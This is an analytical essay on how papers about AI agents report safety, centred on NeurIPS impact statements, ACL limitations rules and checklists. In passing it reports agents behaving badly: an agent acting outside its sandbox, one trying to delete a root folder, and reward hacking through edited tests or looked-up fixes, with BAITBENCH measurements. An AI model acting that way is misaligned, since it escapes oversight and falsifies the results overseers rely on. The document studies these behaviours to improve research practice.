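# How capability papers on autonomous agents discuss or omit safety

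## What a capability paper can report about safety, and how a change is measured

Papers on AI agents often lead with a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the agent completed. They can omit what the agent did wrong during those tasks.

The abstract of *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the agent model ROME scored 57.40% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. It also mentions safety checks on the training data. The paper reports only in a later section that ROME had acted outside its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it.

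*Let It Flow* is a capability paper, meaning a paper or technical report whose main claim is that a system performs a task better than earlier systems. Conferences, journals, companies and a few governments have tried to get more about safety into such papers. Whether they succeeded depends partly on what one counts.

### Agents and the loop that trains them

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on a computer or other environment. Most current agents consist of a language model and software that lets it run commands, browse the web or edit files. Many learn their skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that earn reward more likely.

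*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a small example in which a model tries to fix a bug reported in a public code repository. The model types commands in a sandbox with no internet connection, and its attempt earns the reward only if the repository's own tests pass afterwards. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps of successful attempts more likely.

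In its most common form, the algorithm takes each attempt's reward and subtracts the average reward for all attempts at the same bug. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at one bug and 4 of them pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, drops such groups of attempts for this reason. It uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, about 25,000 attempts, for each adjustment of the model.

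Nothing in this calculation depends on how an attempt came to pass.

### Why agents raise questions that a chat model does not

A chat model produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent can act on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, warns that an agent's failure could cause harm with no opportunity for a human to step in. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM. One recalled that the company's security team had caught an agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything else on a machine.

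Agents can also break limits that people set for them. Developers often write those limits as instructions in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow. Eight of the 35 developers raised this risk, and one told Lee and colleagues that the constraints on the agent were "not really constraints". A model's safety score in chat is also weak evidence about its safety as an agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites experiments in which web-browsing agents attempted harmful tasks that the same underlying model refused in a chat window.

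Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. A code change can pass its tests even if the agent did not arrive at it honestly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several shortcuts a coding agent can take, such as looking up the original human fix, editing the tests, or writing code that satisfies only the tests it can see. The paper argues that locking down the environment beforehand cannot fully prevent this, because the shortcuts depend on how the agent chooses to look for information.

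*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three artificial data-analysis tasks to measure how often agents would take them. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up an answer instead of predicting it. A hidden second test contained only new users or devices, so looking up answers failed there. Across seven agents, the two AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, although one model, GPT-5.4, fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

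Because these tasks were designed to tempt agents to cheat, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, the figure does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But it does show that researchers can measure this hazard, so difficulty of measurement is a poor excuse for leaving it out of a capability paper.

### Where safety can appear

A reader who wants to know what an agent did wrong has several places to look, and different people control each of them.

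| Place | What it contains | Who asks for it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | Possible good and bad effects of the work on society | Some conferences | Reviewers, then any reader |
| Limitations section | Where the method or evidence falls short | Some conferences and journals | Reviewers, then any reader |
| Paper checklist | Answers to fixed questions on ethics, impact and reproducibility | Some conferences, at submission | Reviewers, and any reader where the conference prints it |
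| Safety evaluation | Tests for harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities, with results | Often nobody; sometimes journal referees, company policy or law | Other researchers, customers, regulators |
| System card | How a developer tested a model or product for risks, and its safeguards | Mostly the company itself; in some places law | Customers, journalists, regulators |
| Release decision | The choice to publish, delay, restrict or withhold a system, its weights, code or data | The authors or their employer; in some places law | Anyone who wants to use the system |

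At a conference, the reviewers are the main check. They mostly judge technical merit, but they can raise an ethics flag to request an ethical examination of the submission. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) includes the form for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The flag on that form is optional, and its categories cover discrimination, harmful applications, research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance and plagiarism. A reviewer worried that an agent had tampered with its own tests would have to fit the concern into one of these categories. The form for NeurIPS, another such conference, has a more relevant option, for missing safeguards or disclosure (*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, 2026).

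Computer-security conferences have gone further. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six of them. All six reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, and two require an ethics section with its own heading. Only USENIX Security unconditionally requires authors to list either the steps they took to reduce harm (mitigations) or the risks they left unaddressed.

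Companies face fewer outside demands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as still largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes are beginning to require parts of it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. The release decision matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall them after release.

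### Five levels of disclosure

A five-level scale is a better guide than a section's heading to how much a reader learns from the section. The sentences below are invented examples about one imaginary coding agent, Mender.

1. Nothing: "Mender fixes 61% of the bugs in the test set, four points more than the best earlier agent."
2. A general remark: "Like any powerful technology, coding agents could cause harm, and developers should deploy them with care."
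3. A named hazard: "Mender can edit the tests that decide its reward, and so may earn the reward without fixing the bug."
4. A measured hazard: "In 43 of 1,000 attempts that we inspected, Mender edited a test instead of the faulty code."
5. A changed method or release: "We therefore made the test files read-only, trained Mender again, and withheld the first version."

The second level is common in papers and easy to recognise. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) says in its section on ethics and broader impacts that agents could do more harm than ordinary language models "if careful safeguards are not in place", and calls for further research. The warning is true, but it applies equally to any other agent, so the reader learns nothing about this one.

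Moving a paper from level one to level three requires only writing. Level four requires an experiment, and level five requires a decision to sacrifice time, performance or a release. A rule that moves papers from level one to level two therefore changes only their wording. A rule that moves them to level four changes what researchers measure, but the research or the release itself changes only at level five.

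The scale grades how much a paper discloses about safety, not how safe its agent is. An agent whose developers report 43 bad attempts may be safer than one whose developers never looked. The scale also grades each hazard separately, so a paper can reach level five on reward hacking and stay at level one on misuse by criminals. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* describes a "multi-layer defense against reward hacking", which is a change of method. But the paper presents it as a way to keep training stable, and a defence against reward hacking does not by itself protect anyone outside the company.

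Happe and Cito found the same distinction when they audited 54 papers on agents that break into computer systems. Of these papers, 91% described some protection for the experiment itself, such as a sandbox or a human who confirms commands, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against someone else using the agent to attack a victim. Anyone placing a paper at level five should therefore ask whom the change protects.

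### Evidence that a rule changed reporting

Suppose a conference starts to require a discussion of safety, and the share of its agent papers that report a measured hazard rises from 10% to 25%. This before-and-after comparison is necessary to show that the requirement had an effect, but it is not sufficient. Agents also became more capable and more notorious over the same years, so the share might have risen anyway.

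A comparison group helps with this. If the share at a similar conference with no such rule rose from 10% to 22%, the estimate of the rule's effect is the difference between the two changes:

(25 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 3 percentage points.

The estimate assumes that the two conferences would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted a rule. It can also be too low, because authors whom the first conference rejects often send the same paper, with the new section, to the second. Comparing a preprint (a version posted online before peer review) with the published version of the same paper is a closer comparison, because the system and usually the authors stay the same, but the authors may have revised the paper for reasons other than the rule.

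The remaining check is whether more than the wording changed, because audits have found that papers discuss risks more often than they report mitigations. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, 57% of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse their agent, but only 15% included a concrete countermeasure. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a review of 176 papers on language models that interpret human behaviour, found a smaller gap, with 55% mentioning ethics and 43% reporting at least one mitigation that the authors had carried out. The two reviews count different things as mitigation, so their figures can't be used to rank the two fields. When Happe and Cito applied the most charitable definitions they could think of, their ratio of recognition to mitigation fell from about 4:1 to 1.37:1. A before-and-after study therefore has to fix its definitions once and apply them to both periods.

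Several things can still make safety reporting appear to change when it has not. The most obvious is growth in submissions. If 20 of 1,000 papers report a measured hazard one year and 40 of 4,000 do so a few years later, the count has doubled but the share has halved.

The choice of papers can mislead just as badly. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers on agents and found technical measures in 83% and safety measures in 53%. They included only papers that proposed or applied an evaluation method, and their safety category covered robustness, legal compliance and explainability. So 53% is probably much too high as an estimate of the share of capability papers that test for misbehaviour by the agent. Happe and Cito drew 35 papers from an index of published work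 and found 19 preprints by following citations. Authors had released code or attack prompts for 68% of the preprints and 40% of the indexed papers. With so few papers, that difference could be chance, but a study whose mix of sources changes between two years might report it as a trend.

Counting headings can miss discussion of safety or overstate it. The contents list of *MiMo-V2.6* has no entry for safety, limitations or impact, yet the abstract mentions reward hacking. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) answers "Yes" to the NeurIPS checklist question on whether it discusses limitations, and explains that it does so without a separate section. Among Happe and Cito's 54 papers, 37% had a titled ethics section and another 31% had ethical remarks elsewhere in the text, which a search for headings would have missed. A paper may also have a heading with only a second-level remark beneath it.

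Omissions are the hardest to interpret. The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described human approval steps, access controls and restrictions on what their agents could do, but this kind of work may never appear in a paper. Companies also withhold some information to protect trade secrets. Happe and Cito treat a missing item as a gap in reporting rather than grounds for accusation, which seems right. If a paper on Mender gives no figure for edited tests, the reader cannot tell whether the researchers found none, found some and didn't report them, or never checked.

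## The NeurIPS broader impact statement of 2020 and its replacement in 2021

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement about its possible effects on society. In 2021 it dropped the requirement and only encouraged authors to discuss negative effects. Three research teams have read what authors wrote.

### The proposal and the rule

The idea of a broader impact statement goes back to *It's Time to Do Something*, a blog post of March 2018 that was reissued three years later (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). It criticized computer scientists for advertising the benefits of their work and leaving out the harms, as if doctors wrote about a treatment and ignored its side effects. It proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

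This standard demanded a lot of authors, who would have to support each claimed effect with citations to research or reputable journalism and address any relevant harm that the media had covered widely. For example, Hecht and colleagues thought that the inventor of a new system for crowdwork, in which many people do small paid tasks online, should ideally design it so that it did not encourage very low pay. That would count as a changed method, level five on the disclosure scale. They argued that conferences should still publish a paper even if its reviewers and authors agree that it will do more harm than good, and that the profession should hold researchers to account for the projects they choose.

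NeurIPS announced a milder rule in February 2020, less than four months before the paper deadline. Authors had to discuss both good and bad consequences in a section that did not count towards the page limit. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) let those with very theoretical or general work write that the discussion was not applicable, and supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" for them to use. It also promised not to reject any paper solely because of this section.

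Reviewers had little power to enforce the rule. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked them whether each submission adequately addressed broader impact. They could answer "yes", "no" or "only partially", but a "no" had no automatic consequences.

About 9% of submissions had no broader impact statement, according to figures from the programme chairs cited in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021). With more than 9,000 submissions, that is more than 800 papers. These papers could still be accepted, but their authors then had to add a statement to the final version.

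NeurIPS also had a separate ethical review that could lead to rejection. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) reprints the chairs' account. Reviewers flagged papers, and the thirteen with strong technical reviews went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. The chairs rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset or rewriting the impact section. So a few papers did change because of the ethical review, rather than the requirement to write a statement.

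### What authors wrote in 2020

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) extracted the statements from the PDFs of all 1,898 accepted papers and added the authors' affiliations and the subject area chosen at submission. They counted any statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt. After reading the 361 shorter ones, they judged that 185 papers, or 10% of the total, had opted out. The figure is approximate because 74 of the short statements were hard to classify, including one with no detail beyond the phrase "brings risk" about its method.

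The median statement was 138 words long, and the shortest was two, "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented OpenAI's GPT-3. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had contributed mainly that analysis. OpenAI evidently treated the section as research and assigned people to it, which very few others did.

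Opt-out rates varied much more by subject area than by affiliation. A quarter of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. The rate was 11% for purely academic papers, 9% for collaborations between universities and companies, and 7% for purely industrial papers, though the industrial figure is based on only eight opt-outs. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words in those whose authors all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that company ethics programmes or ease of writing in English might explain the difference, but they cannot tell which from their data.

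The researchers counted words to compare how much the statements discussed positive and negative impacts. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". The researchers admit that this measure is crude, since an author may mention a use in healthcare as a benefit without using any positive word.

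Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements in random order and sorted what they found into themes. They stopped at 300, when new statements were adding little. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements, followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), and privacy (19%). Effects on employment and effects on the media, such as fake news, each appeared in 6%.

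Efficiency is an odd thing to find at the top of a list of consequences for society. Some papers did link it to society, for example by arguing that faster training uses less energy. Others used the statement to promote their technical contribution again, reporting only that their method was faster.

The statements varied just as widely in specificity. The most specific worked through a case such as parole decisions, while the least specific said only that consequences depended on how people used the method. Sixty-four percent of the statements identified who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might arrive, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones.

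About 31% of the statements recommended some way to reduce harm. In 24%, the authors named or implied who should act, such as practitioners, companies, policymakers or other researchers, and in the other 7% they did not specify anyone. Some authors took on a task themselves, such as joining policy discussions, but these recommendations were for later action. Nanayakkara and colleagues noticed that authors wrote about their work in retrospect, and concluded that most had probably completed the statement near the end of the project, after they had chosen their methods and data.

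### What reinforcement-learning papers said

The 2020 conference had 183 papers on reinforcement learning and planning, a tenth of the total. Few if any resembled today's language-model agents, but they involved training systems to pursue rewards, and could have discussed what happens when such systems earn rewards in ways their designers did not intend.

Other fields had the highest and lowest values on the overall measures, so the opt-out rate for these papers must lie between 2% and 24%, and the average length of their impact statements between 118 and 203 words. The best-known example of what the statements said comes from Nanayakkara and colleagues, who quote a paper that listed its benefits and then added that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities", including its own. That sentence names a hazard but attributes it to the whole field,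 so it belongs at level two.

Two other agent papers in the sample show the range. A paper on playing text-based games recommended privacy protections during data collection, training and deployment, which is sensible advice for AI in general but has little to do with an agent exploring an imaginary house. A paper on groups of cooperating agents, with drone deliveries as a possible use, warned that individual agents might behave in ways that people would find irrational or could not interpret. This warning reaches level three because it concerns what the agents themselves might do.

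Neither large study reports a theme for agents that game their reward or act outside their limits. The closest themes, safety and robustness, are both broad. Ashurst and colleagues counted the word "safety" 202 times in 1,898 statements, so at most 11% of papers used it, and some of those were about self-driving cars or medicine. Their dataset is public and labelled by subject, so someone could read all 183 reinforcement-learning statements and count the hazards mentioned.

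### The checklist and the ethics reviews of 2021

The organisers of the 2021 conference concluded from a survey that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the compulsory section with a paper checklist that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion wherever they liked, and omitting it was not grounds for rejection. It now counted towards the page limit, but everyone received an extra page for this and other new requirements. New ethics guidelines included examples of harms and a request that authors discuss ways to reduce them.

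Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact". They found a statement in 768 papers (32.9%) and closely read a random sample of 231 of these (30%).

Many of these authors attributed the risks to factors outside their control. They warned of malicious users in 14% of the statements, and of people applying the method where it was unsuitable in 18%. Some argued that their paper added nothing to the known problems of its subfield. Others left the matter to practitioners, advising them to take "care" but explaining little about what that would involve. Although the question now asked about negative effects, 36% of the statements discussed positive ones, usually alongside the negative.

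Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2% (five papers) reported putting one into practice. If the sample is representative, about 17 of the conference's 2,334 papers did so. One of the five addressed the environmental impact of training large models with an algorithm that needed less computation. This counts as a changed method, but the algorithm would have been worth publishing even without the environmental concern.

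Two examples concern agents. A paper on learning to imitate an expert's behaviour warned that the result would be harmful if that behaviour was flawed. Another paper suggested using data on human preferences to adjust and filter trained agents before deployment, so that they would better match human values. This remedy addressed a fairly specific hazard, but the paper left it for future deployments.

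The 2021 ethics review was much broader than the one in 2020. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's aim as "educational, not prohibitive". The organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers, including those with no chance of acceptance. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that they were revised, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. The separate datasets and benchmarks track rejected another, partly for ethical reasons.

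Chance played a large part in which papers were flagged for ethics review. In an experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, when two ethics reviewers examined a paper, both saw an ethical issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they split in the remaining 26%.

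Late in the process, the organisers searched all submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed, such as ones that used datasets their creators had withdrawn. They list fake content, surveillance, and the handling of data about people as the most common problems. None of these concerned an agent's behaviour during training or testing. A keyword search for withdrawn datasets is easy to write, but it is harder to think of one that would catch an agent that rewrote its own tests, unless the paper already reported it.

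Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two thirds of the reviews asked authors to add something, and 6% asked them to remove something. Requests to identify or discuss an issue (51%) were more common than requests to reduce a harm (27%). Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and accepted at least some of the advice in every reply. One team promised to replace an image dataset that its creators had retracted, saying they had used it only because an earlier paper had. But the conference did not check whether authors kept such promises unless acceptance was conditional. The sample is also skewed toward favorable cases, because it covers accepted papers and a few rejected ones whose authors chose to publish their reviews. The ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers are not public.

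### Comparing the two years

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | NeurIPS required a statement on good and bad effects | NeurIPS encouraged a discussion of negative effects |
| Page limit | Statement did not count | Statement counted, with one extra page for all new items |
| Accepted papers with a statement | 90%, by Ashurst and colleagues' count | 33%, by Liu and colleagues' count |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words, for statements in the main text |
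| Papers that received an ethics review | 13 | 250 in the main track |
| Conditional acceptances on ethical grounds | 7 | 8 |
| Rejections on ethical grounds | 4 | 1 in the main track |

The fall from 90% to 33% is hard to explain without the rule change, since it happened within a year at the same conference, while public concern about AI was hardly fading. Differences in counting can account for only part of it. Liu and colleagues could have missed statements that used none of their search phrases. They checked 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed statements, but with so small a sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. That would raise the 2021 share to about 48%, still far below 90%.

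So the requirement changed whether authors wrote a statement, but it is much less clear which part of the 2021 reform made them stop. NeurIPS simultaneously made the statement optional, counted it toward the page limit, narrowed it to negative effects and added a checklist. Any of these changes may have led an author to leave it out. There is also no comparison group, because nobody counted statements over the same two years at a similar conference without such a rule.

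The quality of the statements is even harder to compare. The median length fell even though the 2021 statements were voluntary, possibly because the page limit was tighter. In 2020 about 31% of statements made some recommendation for reducing harm, and in 2021 about 13% proposed or carried out a mitigation. The two teams defined these categories differently, which may explain the drop. Neither team counted how many papers measured a hazard, so their results provide no evidence that the rule changed what researchers tested.

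In 2020, only papers with strong technical reviews reached the ethics reviewers, so an ethical rejection often decided the outcome. In 2021, the ethics reviewers also saw weak papers, most of which would have been rejected anyway. The drop in ethical rejections therefore does not mean that the conference had become more lenient. Flagging stayed uncommon in later years, at 4.4% of submissions in 2022 and 3.8% in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023).

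### Filler or the beginnings of a norm

Critics expected the requirement to produce filler, and readers of an online forum were already arguing about this when the call for papers came out. In the comments on *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), one wrote that Goodhart's law was "poised to strike", meaning that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Another replied, in effect, that some extra fluff was acceptable if machine-learning researchers slowly came to see safety as normal to discuss.

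Hecht and colleagues had discouraged boilerplate but thought that even boilerplate would improve on a literature in which papers "almost never consider negative impacts at all". The 2020 statements meet that low standard. But the argument assumes that boilerplate does no harm, which Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) questioned in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. They warned that a shallow statement can give readers a false sense of security and teach researchers to treat ethics as a box to tick once the real work is over.

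The NeurIPS broader impact statements had a discouraging precedent. A British research funder had asked nanoscientists to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their proposed projects. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

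Prunkl and colleagues nevertheless thought a requirement was worth trying. Even without the threat of rejection, it could get researchers used to thinking about consequences, and over time some might choose different projects. But they called success "by no means guaranteed" and said it depended on things NeurIPS had mostly not provided, including a clear purpose, proper guidance and some reward for writing good statements. They suggested prizes for the best ones, for example.

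The evidence from 2020 mostly supports the critics' view of the statements' content. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which most respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement and many regarded it as a burden. Some of the filler came from the organisers, whose model sentence for papers without foreseeable consequences appeared word for word in published statements, with no reason given.

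The evidence on norms is more mixed. Two thirds of authors stopped writing statements as soon as they became optional, which suggests a weak norm, but one year is very little time to form one. A third of papers still carried a statement. Their authors may include some who learned the habit in 2020, some prompted by the new checklist, and some who would have written about harms anyway. The practice also spread among conference organisers. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, notes that NeurIPS still asked about negative impacts in its 2023 checklist and that ICML had since introduced its own compulsory statement.

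Another criticism concerns timing, and it seems more serious for anyone who wants safer systems. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues that conferences enforce such rules only at the end of a project, after researchers have fixed their data, models and methods of evaluation. By then, researchers can do little except describe the risks. Stanford University therefore moved the review to the funding stage. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022) reports that applicants must identify the risks their project poses to society and explain how the research design will reduce them.

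The 2020 rule was a weak test of the original proposal. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist on evidence and reject vague claims, but NeurIPS asked reviewers for an opinion about the broader impact section and promised authors that it would not reject a paper because of that section alone.

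## Compulsory limitations sections and checklists at language-processing conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS required a statement on societal impact but promised not to reject a paper over it alone. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) later began requiring a limitations section in every paper, and it rejects papers without one before full review.

ACL and its sister conferences, such as EMNLP and NAACL, cover natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Agents fall within the field because most run on language models. ACL Rolling Review, these conferences' shared paper-reviewing service, has a subject area called "LLM Agents for NLP".

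### The rules and how they came in

EMNLP's 2022 call for papers introduced a rule that authors must discuss the limits of their work in a section titled "Limitations", which comes after the conclusion and does not count towards the page limit. ACL adopted almost the same wording for its 2023 conference. ACL Rolling Review, which had treated the section as optional, made it compulsory in December 2023.

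The Responsible NLP checklist is slightly older. ACL Rolling Review introduced it in late 2021 and described it in *Arr Changes December* (2021) as "intended to inform and educate". A few months later it had become a condition of publication at NAACL 2022, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. ACL published authors' answers alongside their papers in 2023, and EMNLP did so in 2025. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL Rolling Review said that later conferences would do the same, and hoped that authors would think harder about their answers if these were public.

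These are the rules in force in 2026:

| | Limitations section | Ethics section | Responsible NLP checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Compulsory | Encouraged | Compulsory |
| Counts towards the page limit | No | No | No |
| Penalty | Rejection without full review if it is missing | None for leaving it out, though ACL can reject a paper that handles an ethical concern badly | Possible rejection without full review if the answers are misleading or incomplete |

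Reviewers help enforce these requirements. ACL Rolling Review tells them to flag a paper that has no limitations section or that badly misuses the checklist, for example by answering "yes" to everything. They can send a paper with a possible ethical problem to a separate ethics review, but such a problem is not grounds for rejecting the paper without review.

The guidelines also protect candid authors. Reviewers should not copy the limitations section into their list of weaknesses, and if they think an admitted limitation invalidates the work, they must justify that view. This is sensible, because if required disclosures lowered a paper's score, authors would learn to disclose only trivial limitations.

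### Limitations and risks are separate questions

Two checklist questions apply to every submission: whether the authors described the limitations of their work and whether they discussed its potential risks. Papers must include a section on limitations, but not one on risks.

The organisers' examples of good limitations are technical. ACL's *Main Conference* (2022), the call for papers for 2023, encouraged authors to explain why a method might fail in other languages, rather than just note that they had tested it only in English. Its other examples included handling long texts poorly and needing a lot of computing power. ACL Rolling Review's guidance on the checklist also lists strong assumptions and narrow testing as limitations. An author could follow all of this advice without considering whether the system might hurt anyone.

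The guidance on risks is much more relevant to safety. It mentions disinformation, surveillance, privacy and attacks on models, and suggests that authors consider harm from correct use, wrong results and misuse. An agent that deletes a user's files would fit under wrong results, though none of the examples describes an agent acting outside its limits. But authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the guidance says this is not grounds for rejection. It also says that many papers are expected to be foundational research with no particular application.

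### What authors answered in 2025

The best evidence on the checklist comes from *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), which collected the published checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. Of these papers, 1,809 were in the main track and the rest were in Findings, a second tier of accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to extract the answers, then checked 71 papers by hand and found three errors in 2,911 items.

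In the main track, 53% of authors did not answer "yes" to the question about risks. Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as dismissing the risks of their work. That is too strong, because the guidance leaves room for papers with no obvious application. The analysis covers only 223 "no" answers, about 12% of main-track papers, so roughly 40% apparently marked the question as not applicable, although it is meant for every submission. Authors who choose "not applicable" do not have to explain why.

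About one in six of the 223 who answered "no" left the explanation blank, compared with only 3% of authors who declined to describe their use of AI assistants. Across all questions, about 45% of the explanations for a "no" were blank or at most ten words long. Word count is a crude measure of quality, as Jinnath and Zhao admit, since ten words can be enough for an explanation.

Authors also often filled in the checklists carelessly. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%), they answered "no" to a general question but "yes" to one that depended on it, for instance by saying that they had not used or created any data, code or models and then that they had documented them.

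The remaining 47% said they had discussed risks, but the true share is probably lower. Some pointed to their limitations section for this discussion, and Jinnath and Zhao found that such sections sometimes contained only technical details. They did not count how often this happened. They also did not report agent papers separately, so the figure for agents could be higher or lower.

Jinnath and Zhao did not compare these answers with earlier ones, although they mention a set of 1,975 checklist responses from ACL 2023, which its creators published without analysing the answers. No study seems to have measured how often limitations sections discuss safety, before or after they became compulsory. There also seems to be no published count of papers rejected for lacking the section. The organisers of ACL 2022 reported that 71 of 2,917 submissions in one round were rejected without review, mostly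 for formatting, but that was before the limitations rule.

The effects of ethics review are easier to trace than those of limitations sections. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) says that reviewers flagged 218 of 4,864 submissions for ethical concerns. Senior chairs cut the list to 75, and ethics reviewers examined 69 of those. They asked for changes to 43 papers, most of which then failed on technical grounds. The other 16 were accepted on condition that the changes were made. The chairs checked the final versions and confirmed that all 16 had been changed, whereas nobody checks limitations sections in this way. Only one paper was rejected because of the ethics review.

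### What reproducibility checklists achieved

Researchers have studied checklists on reproducibility (whether others can repeat an experiment and get similar results) more closely than checklists on risk. Reproducibility is a favourable test case for checklists because readers can easily see whether a paper states a model's size or links to its code.

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the checklist as part of a programme that also included a code submission policy and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. All three ran in the same year, so a change in authors' behaviour could be due to any of them.

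The NeurIPS figures show how reliable authors' answers are. At submission, 38.8% said they had made their code available, but the share was 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) cites these numbers and reduces the NLP figure by the same proportion. There, 46% of authors claimed to link to code, so the true share might be about 33%.

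Magnusson and colleagues' own study covers 10,405 submissions to four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to complete the checklist but could answer "no" to any item. To see whether reporting had improved, the researchers compared the answers for accepted papers with 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 that earlier researchers had checked by hand. Papers reported eight of the ten comparable items more often after the conferences introduced the checklist, including the range of settings tried and summary statistics such as error bars.

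This is a fairly weak association. The later figures are authors' own claims, which tend to be too high, while the earlier ones come from people who read the papers. With only 50 papers, an earlier rate of 50% could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. There was also no comparison group, and reporting standards may have been rising anyway. The improvement, if any, did not continue. Across the four conferences, the rates for each item differed by about two points on average, which Magnusson and colleagues interpret as stagnation.

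Papers with more "yes" answers were also accepted more often, but this does not show that completing the checklist helped, because better papers probably report more anyway. Papers with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors clicked through the form without considering each question, and that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklist answers.

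Conferences often accepted papers whose authors admitted omissions. Nearly one in eleven submissions with new data neither shared the data nor described how it was collected, and 29% of those were accepted, compared with 39% of all submissions. Reviewers rated papers that linked to code as more reproducible, but these were accepted at almost the same rate as papers that didn't. If reviewers are this lenient about reproducibility, which bears directly on whether a result is true, they are unlikely to be stricter about a question on risks without stronger enforcement.

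### Where an agent's misbehaviour would go

Suppose a paper on Mender, the imaginary coding agent used earlier to illustrate the levels of disclosure, is submitted to EMNLP. Its "Limitations" section states that the agent was tested only on Python projects and that each repair needs hundreds of calls to a language model. This satisfies the rule, and coverage and cost are the kinds of limitation that the organisers give as examples. The paper stays at level one because the section names no hazard.

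The paper would reach level three if it added one sentence saying that Mender can edit the tests that decide its reward. That sentence would not count toward the eight-page limit.

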